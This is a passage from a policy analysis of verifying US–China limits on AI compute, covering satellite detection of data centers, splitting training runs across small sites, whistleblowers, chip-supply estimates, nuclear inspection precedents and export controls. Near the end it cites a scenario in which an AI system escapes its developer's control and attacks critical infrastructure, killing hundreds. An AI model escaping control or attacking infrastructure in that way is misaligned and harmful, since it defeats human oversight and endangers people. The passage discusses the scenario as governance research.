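| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
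| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious, while an air-cooled chiller on a roof is not.

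They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that threshold is thin and comes from a single project, Joshua Clymer's classifier for finding data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

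The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that gap. Four misses are also little evidence, because a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Searching a country for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Epoch AI locates American data centers from news, permits and satellite images, but still expects to miss some obscure ones, even though most owners aren't hiding anything. It warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. One hundred megawatts is ten times the size at which Clymer's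 classifier began to fail.

False alarms make a national search even harder. If a country had 200,000 large industrial buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred (both figures are invented), the verifier would have 2,000 buildings to check and would need the state's permission to enter any of them.

As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit in a building that draws too little electricity for satellites to find. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts supports about 8,400 H100e at the site's present ratio and would support about 23,000 at the projected one. A satellite that can find every 10-megawatt building would then miss clusters with much more computing power than those it misses now.

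### When the owner is hiding it

If a state actively conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They expect 100,000 to be difficult to hide but can't exclude it with full confidence. They say researchers have not studied concealment enough, so these limits are rougher than those for unconcealed sites. The 10^26 run needs 29,000 H100s, which is well within the range that can't be ruled out.

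Other sensors can help, but each has its own weakness.

- **Electricity records** would show a steady 10-megawatt load. So would a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has at least 137 of those. The verifier would also need the power company's cooperation, and a state could avoid the company altogether by generating its own electricity.
- **Aircraft and drones** see more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.
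- **Ground sensors** can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site. They have to be close to it, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country.

Sensors of this kind would not help if the undeclared chips were inside a declared data center. A state could put them in a hidden room or, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out, mix them in with the declared chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips in the server rooms to find any that were mixed in. To detect undeclared data centers, the paper suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and operate them.

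Finding a data center doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) notes that the owner would have to monitor and report how the chips are used. This matters less if every chip must be declared, because an undeclared data center is then a violation whatever it runs.

### Spreading one run over many sites

A state could also use distributed training to spread the work across sites too small to stand out. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites exchange compressed updates and combine them. Because these exchanges are infrequent, ordinary internet connections can be enough, even though the connections between servers in a normal data center are thousands of times faster.

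Distributed training wastes computation because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman modeled an extreme case in which no site has more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the superintelligence treaty proposal. Training with 10^25 operations this way costs about three times as much as doing it in one place.

The penalty for spreading training across many sites grows quickly with scale. In Rahman's model, a run of 10^26 operations would need about $3.8 billion of hardware in thousands of places, yet the resulting AI would only be as good as one trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations in one data center. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer.

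A state would not have to go nearly that far to stay under the satellites' limit. Scher and Thiergart's earlier example used sites of 5,000 H100s and a cost penalty of 30 percent. With that penalty, the 10^26 run would need about 38,000 H100s for 100 days, which would fit in eight such sites. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, which falls in the range where Clymer's sample had no data centers. Splitting the run this way would make satellite images much less useful at a fairly modest extra cost.

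Splitting the run makes the supply ceiling slightly more effective, though, because a split run is less efficient and so needs more chips. Rahman lists chip tracking among the best countermeasures for this reason, and thinks limiting bandwidth or watching internet traffic would probably not work.

Rahman warns that an inspector who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. The inspector would not have to prove that under the treaty proposal's 16-chip rule. But if an agreement covered only thousands of chips with a common owner, a site with 900 might be legal by itself, and the inspector would have to show who controlled the others.

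### People who know about the site

Small sites are harder for satellites to find than large ones, but an employee can report a room with 100 chips as easily as a building with 100,000. Scher and colleagues note that a data center involves many people, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Even a carefully compartmentalized state project would need many of them. These people may also know what the chips are used for, which satellite images can't show.

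The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and for how long. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling a foreign government about the project and being believed. If 500 people know, the chance of at least one such leak is about 39 percent in the first year and 63 percent over two years. If 50 people know, it is about 5 percent a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but the example illustrates why splitting a project over many sites can be risky, since each new site needs its own builders and technicians.

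There is a similar trade-off between the number of chips a state must hide and how long it must hide them. A state could do the 10^26 run with 7,900 chips instead of 29,000 by taking a year instead of 100 days, but it would have to keep the secret more than three times as long.

In Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding secret projects. He suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, because an engineer in an authoritarian state would risk much more than a job.

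Interviews can reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to question a facility's staff, and Scher would extend this to AI researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing the interview. That official could protect researchers from mistreatment but could also frighten them into silence. The convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though no member has ever done so.

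Intelligence agencies can look for a project without knowing where it is by following money, intercepting messages and noticing when well-known researchers take jobs that nobody can explain. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is small enough for such a search to be practical. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START protected this kind of work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's remote monitoring.

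A supply ceiling could help investigators decide where to look first. If the records show that 50,000 chips are missing and identify the last companies to buy them, the verifier can start by questioning those companies, whereas a satellite analyst without that information has to start by searching the whole country.

Still, nobody can say how likely these methods are to succeed. A satellite classifier can be tested on known data centers, but there is no comparable sample of secret AI projects. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace. He also expects AI systems to do much or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A project with fewer human researchers would have fewer people who could expose it.

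### The largest fleet a state could hide

Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, the largest fleet of any company. The table compares possible undeclared stocks with that fleet and shows how many 10^26-operation runs each stock could complete in a year.

| Undeclared H100e | Share of Google's fleet | Runs of 10^26 operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 percent | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 percent | 12 |
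| 500,000 | 10 percent | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 percent | 126 |

If the ceiling is anywhere in this range, the state can't be hiding as many chips as Google or OpenAI, which has 2 to 3 million. The public figures for China are less reassuring, because the high estimate for smuggled chips is 1.6 million H100e, not far below the low estimate for OpenAI. But those chips reached China through many sellers, and the government would have to gather them from their current owners without anyone noticing.

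How reassuring this is depends on what the other parties may do with their own chips. If the agreement lets Google and OpenAI keep developing AI under inspection, a secret project with 100,000 H100e would probably struggle to keep up with them. If the agreement has stopped all large training runs, the secret project has no competitors, and a fleet one-fiftieth the size of Google's could be enough to take the lead. The ceiling is therefore least adequate for the strictest agreements. To rule out even one run of 10^26 operations in a year, a verifier would have to lower the ceiling below 7,900 H100e, or 0.4 percent of a national stock of 2 million.

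## Does outside knowledge of supply make a consent-based agreement more credible?

Outside estimates of chip supply can affect what a state declares, even though they can't rule out a single large training run. A state that expects someone to check the total takes a bigger risk by leaving chips out.

### How an estimate could lead to lighter inspections

Inspectors who have only a state's own list of chips can check what is on it. An estimate of the state's supply, built from foreign records, gives them a total to compare with the list. Scher and colleagues would base this estimate on several years of sales records held by chip makers, server builders and distributors. They think it would offer some protection even against secret state projects, because a classified program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

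If the declaration falls far short of the estimate, the verifier has a documented reason to ask for more access. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become more demanding if doubts remain. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then run a focused investigation, then require closer monitoring of one part of the state's computing. After that it could demand that some data centers pause, or impose a partial penalty. An honest state could end the process early by producing the missing chips or proof of their destruction.

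The state also has to write its declaration without knowing how accurate the verifier's estimate is. Suppose a state with a million chips considers hiding 50,000. The verifier will demand an explanation only if the declaration falls so far below the estimate that an honest state would have a 5 percent chance of showing such a gap. If the estimate has a standard error of 10 percent, the state has a 13 percent chance of facing that demand. If the standard error is 1 percent, the demand is almost certain. A state that thinks standard errors of 1, 5 and 10 percent are equally likely would put its risk at about 46 percent. A poor estimate can therefore deter a state that suspects it might be a good one, though a state could also underrate a good estimate.

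An outside estimate of chip supply can test a state's declaration only if the state declares before seeing the estimate, since it could otherwise declare just enough chips to match. The verifier could deposit its estimate under seal before opening the declaration, which would also answer any accusation that it made up the number afterward.

Finally, inspectors may be able to ask for less access. Avellar proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips through the paperwork from the manufacturer to the final facility, and Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors spot-check samples of sales data. Sampling from the sellers' list can turn up undeclared chips, which never appear on the state's own list. If sellers shipped a million chips to a state and it hid 5,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 600 chips chosen at random from the sellers' list would have a 95 percent chance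 of picking at least one hidden chip. They would need to see the chips at short notice, before anyone could move hidden ones into a declared building, but they would not need to see model weights or code.

Some of the 600 would be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakdowns. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The method would miss smuggled and domestically made chips, because foreign sellers' records wouldn't show them going to that state.

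How much lighter inspections could be depends on the rule. Scher points out that running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so a check that chips are doing only permitted work must cover virtually all relevant clusters to give high confidence.

### Three nuclear cases

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has compared national declarations with outside evidence for decades. It does this under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly every state has promised not to build nuclear weapons.

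Before 1991, Iraq declared a small stock of reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research center. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the fuel in place. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered. At another site, Tarmiya, Iraq was installing machines that separate uranium with magnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned.

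Foreign companies had sold Iraq equipment for the program, but nobody was responsible for adding up those sales and comparing them with Iraq's declaration. A supply estimate might have missed the magnets anyway, because exporters were not watching for such an old method. Similarly, a verifier who counted only stacks of high-bandwidth memory could miss Huawei's AI chips that don't use it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that earlier nuclear inspections, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Every weapons program they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. Governments responded to the failure in Iraq with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more kinds of site at 24 hours' notice.

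In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but outside evidence contradicted this. One isotope in separated plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Samples that inspectors took at the plant suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a few years. American satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste.

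The IAEA asked to inspect both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plant but put off the question of what had happened before 1992. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The evidence exposed a false declaration in less than a year. North Korea let the inspectors take the samples, apparently because it underestimated the laboratory analysis, which supports the idea that a state can misjudge what outsiders know. But the evidence did not get the inspectors into the two sites. They knew which places they wanted to visit but not how much plutonium was missing. A chip ceiling would give a verifier a quantity but no location, which makes it harder to base a request to visit a particular building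 on a shortfall.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the NPT in July 1991. In October it declared its enriched uranium without mentioning the bombs. To check that the declaration was complete, inspectors studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant, which had closed in 1990. They calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and compared the result with the declared amount. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy, which the inspectors resolved with more work on the records and the leftover uranium. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993, and the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration.

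South Africa's case is the closest of the three to a supply ceiling, and it worked because South Africa wanted to convince people. The plant and its records were South African, so the check depended on the state's consent. Counting wafers at SMIC would likewise depend on China's consent, but counting the chips China imports would not.

### How chips differ from plutonium and uranium

States have few peaceful reasons to hide an enrichment plant, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a violation. But a company that runs a shopping site on a thousand smuggled chips may hide them only because it fears American sanctions. A shortfall in chips is therefore weaker evidence of a government's intentions than a shortfall in plutonium.

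Chips also retain no lasting trace of what they were used for. The inspectors in North Korea could date the plutonium from its chemistry, but a processor used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to recommend videos. If inspectors get access late, they may recover every missing chip and never learn what was trained on them.

In other respects, hidden chips are an easier problem than hidden plutonium. Chips have serial numbers, and a hidden stock becomes outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer.

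People disagree about how much missing nuclear material, or how many missing chips, would be dangerous. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that critics think a bomb could require only an eighth to a half of the amounts in the IAEA's definitions. Any figure for how many missing chips are tolerable would attract the same criticism.

### Who can see whose chips

The United States can see much more of China's chip imports than China can see of the American stock. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the rule that reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026 sends the chips through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The stop also lets American officials count the chips. China has no such checkpoint for chips shipped from Taiwan to the United States.

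China can read company accounts, watch construction by satellite and use public estimates. It can also ask some Chinese suppliers. Innolight, based in Suzhou, is a major maker of the optical modules that connect AI servers, and its orders roughly indicate how much its American customers are building. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that methods needing no cooperation show only the broad outline of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power. These methods are least useful for chips that a company designs for itself, like Google's, and for classified government clusters.

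China would also need a more accurate estimate than the United States does. A 1 percent error in the 14.3 million H100e held by the five largest American cloud and internet companies is 143,000 H100e, or more than a tenth of the 1.12 million that the same public data attributed to China.

This leaves the American check on China intact but gives China less reason to sign. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. The United States knows more than China does, and it could correct that imbalance only by opening its own companies' records, so its consent would be needed too.

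### Evidence that a government can't show

Some of the best evidence about hidden chips may come from spies or intercepted messages, and a government that reveals it may lose the source. The IAEA faces this problem constantly. It finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, but an accusation based only on those tips would not be credible, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The paper suggests that a finding gets its international credibility from the agency's own investigation.

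Commercial records can also give a government evidence about chips that it can present without revealing its intelligence sources. For example, it could use secret intelligence to identify a suspicious distributor, then present the distributor's invoices. The accused state might reply that companies under American influence had forged the invoices, but that claim would be harder to maintain if a South Korean memory maker's records showed the same quantities.

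*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use this to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Daley argues that even a record of which chips are available and when they fail could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is.

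A supply estimate reduces doubt about undeclared chips without putting more inspectors inside the state's data centers. But the state would still worry about what else foreign analysts could learn by combining chip records with satellite images and power data.

### Would smuggled chips need an amnesty?

Chinese companies with smuggled chips have a reason to leave them off a declaration even if they would never break a limit on training. American officials could use a list of serial numbers to trace each chip to its first buyer, prosecute whoever diverted it and sanction the current owner. If the owners don't declare these chips, the verifier may find hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for and be unable to tell whether they are in an online retailer's illegal servers or a secret state project.

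Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Their plan includes a program that pays owners to come forward. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored data center, perhaps with subsidized electricity. They would also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret. This program is the closest the plan comes to an amnesty, which would also promise not to use a declaration against the people who made it.

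The promise of amnesty should cover only chips that arrived before a cutoff date, and that date should already have passed when governments announce the promise. Otherwise smugglers would rush to bring in more chips. Some might do so anyway in the hope of a second amnesty. It would also be hard to persuade the U.S. government to offer amnesty, because it would have to stop pursuing some of the smuggling it is now prosecuting and accept that China keeps chips it was never supposed to get.

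In return, the verifier would get a better estimate of how many chips are still missing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that investigators have a secret list of 10,000 smuggled chips, identified by serial number, and 8,000 of them turn up in the amnesty declarations. Owners have then probably declared about 80 percent of all smuggled chips. If they have declared 500,000, the total is about 625,000, and about 125,000 are still missing.

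Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked ones they catch again. The method underestimates the number of chips if owners are more likely to declare chips that investigators already know about, for instance because the police have questioned the owners.

### Do export controls help or hurt verification?

Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Baker and colleagues also list the controls as one way to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the October 2022 controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for chips. It proposes building on them with a "Secure Chips Agreement", which an international agency would help monitor.

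In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, McGuire argued that China would not accept serious limits while it thought it could catch up, and that any such agreement would be impossible to verify. He put the American lead at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He argued that China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to negotiate, and would probably comply for fear that the United States, with its superior models, would catch it cheating.

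Tighter controls might get China to sign. But the plan relies on detecting violations, and tighter controls would make this harder by pushing more of China's supply toward smugglers and its own fabs, the sources that outsiders find hardest to count.

On the other side, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that the cycle of restrictions could undermine the renewed dialogue. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. AsiaOne reported that Washington further restricted China's access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi held their last summit, in Shenzhen. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the two leaders still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. So restrictions don't prevent every agreement,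 though that one did not require China to show anybody its chips.

China has tried to bargain over US chip export controls before. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, its delegation was mainly interested in getting them lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie itself rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, an offer to lift them may win fewer concessions from China than Washington hopes.

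The controls also give China grounds to distrust the estimate itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that measuring chips is contentious because governments can withhold chips as well as monitor them, so verification could be tied to enforcement. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that numbers collected for a treaty would end up with the Commerce Department.

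Denying China chips encourages it to make its own. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says American policy now implicitly accepts this drawback. Tang and Tran write that requiring monitoring of the chips China may buy can have the same effect, because it raises fears of espionage. But they also find that reopening H200 sales doesn't appear to have changed China's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyers also purchase a minimum number of Chinese chips. Lifting the controls therefore probably wouldn't bring most of China's supply back into foreign records.

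The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the first mostly describes third countries and the second describes China. A rough calculation shows the trade-off for China. Suppose it wants 500,000 more H100e. If it buys them openly and the sales records are accurate to 2 percent, the purchase adds 10,000 H100e to the uncertainty about its stock.

If the United States refuses to sell, China might get only 200,000 chips from smugglers, so its real stock would be 300,000 smaller than if the sales had gone ahead. But the high estimate for smuggled chips is about 2.4 times the median. Even if the verifier's best estimate is correct, it would have to allow for about 485,000 smuggled chips, 285,000 more than actually arrived.

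A government should refuse the sale if it mainly wants China to have less computing power, but if it mainly wants to verify an agreement, it might do better to sell the chips and record their serial numbers. Tang and Tran warn that buyers could still redirect the chips after import, and that checking their use inside China would be very difficult.

Enforcing export controls and verifying a treaty require some of the same tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls rely on someone being able to check how buyers use chips and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability. Location checks developed to catch smugglers could later help verify a treaty, provided China believed that they only checked location.

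### If the state still refuses access

North Korea shows that a state can refuse inspection even when the evidence against it is good. A supply ceiling can't prevent a refusal, but it helps the other party decide how to respond. If the refusing state can have at most 5,000 undeclared H100e, its rival could probably keep to the agreement while pressing for an answer. If the ceiling is 500,000, the rival might feel it had to resume its own training at once.

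Governments would have little time to decide. About seven weeks passed between the IAEA's request for access in North Korea and its report to the Security Council, while hidden chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Daley warns that a system is too slow if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. A ceiling on a country's chip supply at least exists before any dispute begins, so governments could agree in advance how large a shortfall in declared chips would trigger a deadline for access.

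Choosing that number would be a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

A wide supply range could cause a similar dispute. Supporters of an agreement with China would cite the median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, while opponents would cite the high one, 1.6 million. Legislators who hear that a rival might be hiding more than a million chips could trust the agreement less than if they had heard no figure. Daley suggests testing verification methods against threats both sides have agreed on beforehand, with independent replication and stated ranges of uncertainty.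 This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

### Records that both sides can use

Suppliers could send their records to a body that both governments help run, so that both know what the records show. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create such a body, under a council on which the United States and China would each have a veto. Within 120 days, every member would give this body a register of all clusters larger than 16 H100s, with their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The United States and China would run their own checks in parallel.

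A register written by the chips' owners has to be checked against other records, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests auditing the supply chain. Nuclear inspectors already have a similar system. Under the Additional Protocol, states report their exports of certain nuclear equipment to the IAEA every three months, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. For chips, the reports could come from TSMC, the memory makers, Nvidia and the server builders, as well as from SMIC, CXMT and Huawei.

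China would have more reason to believe the foreign records if its own staff chose which invoices to check and could visit the plants, including TSMC's in Arizona. American staff would need the same rights at SMIC. Both countries would have to check samples, because Avellar considers it infeasible to track every chip through distributors and resellers in different jurisdictions.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear sites as a precedent. The IAEA inspects them under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

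Companies would not want foreign governments or competitors to read their order books. Suppliers and owners could use a secret formula that the joint body doesn't have to convert serial numbers into codes. The body would then see which codes appear on a supplier's list but not on any owner's, without learning who bought what.

Daley wants this kind of protection throughout the system. The inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is still a conjecture that this can work for AI computing against a determined state.

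If the two governments shared everything, they would weaken the deterrent, because each would know how many chips it could leave undeclared without creating a suspicious gap. They could instead share the supplier records but keep their own intelligence secret, so that China, for example, would not know everything the United States had learned.

The United States and China could start exchanging information before there is any limit to enforce. Scher and colleagues sketch a first stage with limited declarations about chips, followed by yearly confidential reports on the location and capacity of data centers. Nuclear verification also developed gradually. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A first exchange could cover a single shipment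 of licensed H200s. China would confirm which serial numbers had arrived, and the United States would do the same for an equal number of chips at one of its own data centers.

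## Was there ever a window for verifying AI compute, and is it closing?

Comparing the serial numbers of one shipment would be a modest start, and some researchers doubt that governments have time to start so small. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread, bottlenecks in chip production will ease, and AI systems will speed up AI research.

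The case for acting soon is that a chip is easiest to count at the factory, which can record it for almost nothing. Once the chip has left, somebody may have to trace it through distributors, resellers and several countries. Governments should therefore start counting while few firms make AI chips and few chips are in circulation, because every quarter of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to look for. Training methods also keep improving, so a hidden stock too small to matter today could be enough for a violation in two years. If more countries learn to make AI chips in the meantime, their chips may escape the count.

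In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips used for them. Koopmanschap and Barten still cite the paper for its plan to track every new chip from the fab to a monitored data center. No government is known to have set up a register to do this, and chip sales have risen sharply since then.

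| Date | AI computing power sold so far (H100e) | Share of the expected total for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.4–1 million | 1–2 percent |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 3 percent |
| End of 2024 | 7 million | 13 percent |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 38 percent |
| End of 2026 (expected) | 52 million | 100 percent |

The figures up to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which begin in 2022 and so leave out older chips. The upper figure for March 2023 comes from an earlier Epoch AI series that goes back further but covers only Nvidia. The last row assumes the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026. If it does, a register opened when Shavit's paper appeared would have missed only about 1 or 2 percent of today's computing power.

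### Three conditions that can fail separately

An agreement based on chip counts can work only while a few firms make the chips, the chips sold before the count began are few enough to find or ignore, and the states that hold the chips let inspectors check how those chips are used.

Chip production has stayed concentrated throughout, although China's own chips are starting to reduce that concentration. The stock of uncounted chips was fairly small in early 2023 and has since grown at least fiftyfold. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other inspect its data centers, and their talks in September and November 2026 did not change that.

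People who speak of one closing window tend to combine the chances to count new chips, find old ones and inspect data centers, which makes it hard to say what would close the window. A new Chinese fab would make the count of new chips less reliable but wouldn't affect the search for old ones. A diplomatic breakthrough would let inspectors into data centers, but they still wouldn't know where the missing chips are.

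A chip that is missing from a register may still have a known owner, so the growth of the uncounted stock is less alarming than it looks. Five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A verifier could ask those companies for their inventories, and they would have the serial numbers. Chips with no known owner, or whose owners have a reason to lie, are harder to verify. They probably amount to a few million H100 equivalents, out of a total of 52 million.

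### The case that there never was a window

The three conditions have never all held at the same time. In March 2023, when a register would have been nearly complete, no government had proposed mutual inspection of data centers. By the time the United States and China started to discuss the risks of advanced AI, companies had sold millions of unregistered chips.

A window for verification may never have been possible, because it needed both a small stock of uncounted chips and governments willing to accept inspectors. Governments would accept inspectors only if they feared what their rivals' AI could do, and AI became frightening because companies bought millions of chips to build it. If so, the uncounted stock will always be large by the time any government is willing to sign an agreement.

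Baker and colleagues give a reason to hope that consent could come suddenly, perhaps after an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or an experiment that makes the danger plain. They note that rivals cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Neither case is very encouraging for inspections. The test ban that followed the missile crisis left out the tests that needed inspections, and Washington and Moscow did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. Only 17 days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to act against the financing of terrorism. But it relied mainly on states to declare whether they had complied, with no check that their reports were complete.

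A shock might also come too late for the verification methods that researchers are designing now to work. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, attacks critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people, after which governments agree to act. They think verification could be quite difficult if AI systems can already do the work of human experts by then. Security specialists now plan for hacking operations as capable as a thousand people working for years, and a state with such AI systems might deploy the equivalent of 100,000 people. Superintelligent AI might even find new ways to make chips without the factories that inspectors were watching.

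### What concentrated production still allows

The opposing view is that inspectors can start counting late. If nearly every new AI chip passes through a few packaging plants, inspectors can begin recording chips there whenever governments choose. They will have missed the older chips, but those make up a smaller share of the total every month.

The record would have to start at the plants because many chips take months to reach a working data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. A register of working data centers would have left out the other 4 to 8 million.

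Koopmanschap and Barten say the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". They rely mostly on today's market shares, which are weak evidence about 2030. They add that as a violation takes fewer chips, a smaller and simpler secret fab would be enough, so states might be able to hide one. But they argue that the fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips. A verifier would therefore lose the ability to find hidden data centers before hidden fabs, and counting chips at the factory would still work after satellite searches for data centers had stopped being useful.

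That holds for undeclared fabs. It helps less with a declared fab in a country that refuses inspectors, because outsiders would know where the fab was but would still have to guess its output.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart listed the measures that governments would have to start on well before they needed them:

| Measure | Purpose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, attached to each AI chip | Records or restricts what the chip does | 1–3 years to add to existing servers; 2–5 years with new chips |
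| A data center that both sides trust | Repeats part of a declared training run to check the declaration | Possibly years of joint work |
| Tracking and gathering existing chips | Reduces the number of places to inspect | No estimate |
| Tracking the chip supply chain | Prevents secret production | No estimate |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | Lets permitted uses continue with less inspection | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
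| Strong protection against theft of model weights | Keeps a model in a few places where inspectors can watch its use | Possibly many years |

The shared data center is the only item that needs a rival's help from the beginning. Each side would have to be sure that none of the hardware's many suppliers had built in a secret weakness for the other to exploit. Governments and companies could start on the other items at home. For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments make large computing providers report where their chips are, and offer tax breaks to universities and small companies that move theirs into large data centers.

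They also wanted closer tracking of H100 resales throughout 2025. That didn't happen on a large scale, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 280,000 chips into China that year.

The lead times weaken the claim that the option stays open. If an agreement were signed tomorrow, inspectors could be in packaging plants within months, but fitting every existing chip with a secure processor would take one to three years. The servers would also have to be opened to install the processors, so completing the work would require a rival's consent even if starting it did not.

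### Fewer chips needed, more chips counted

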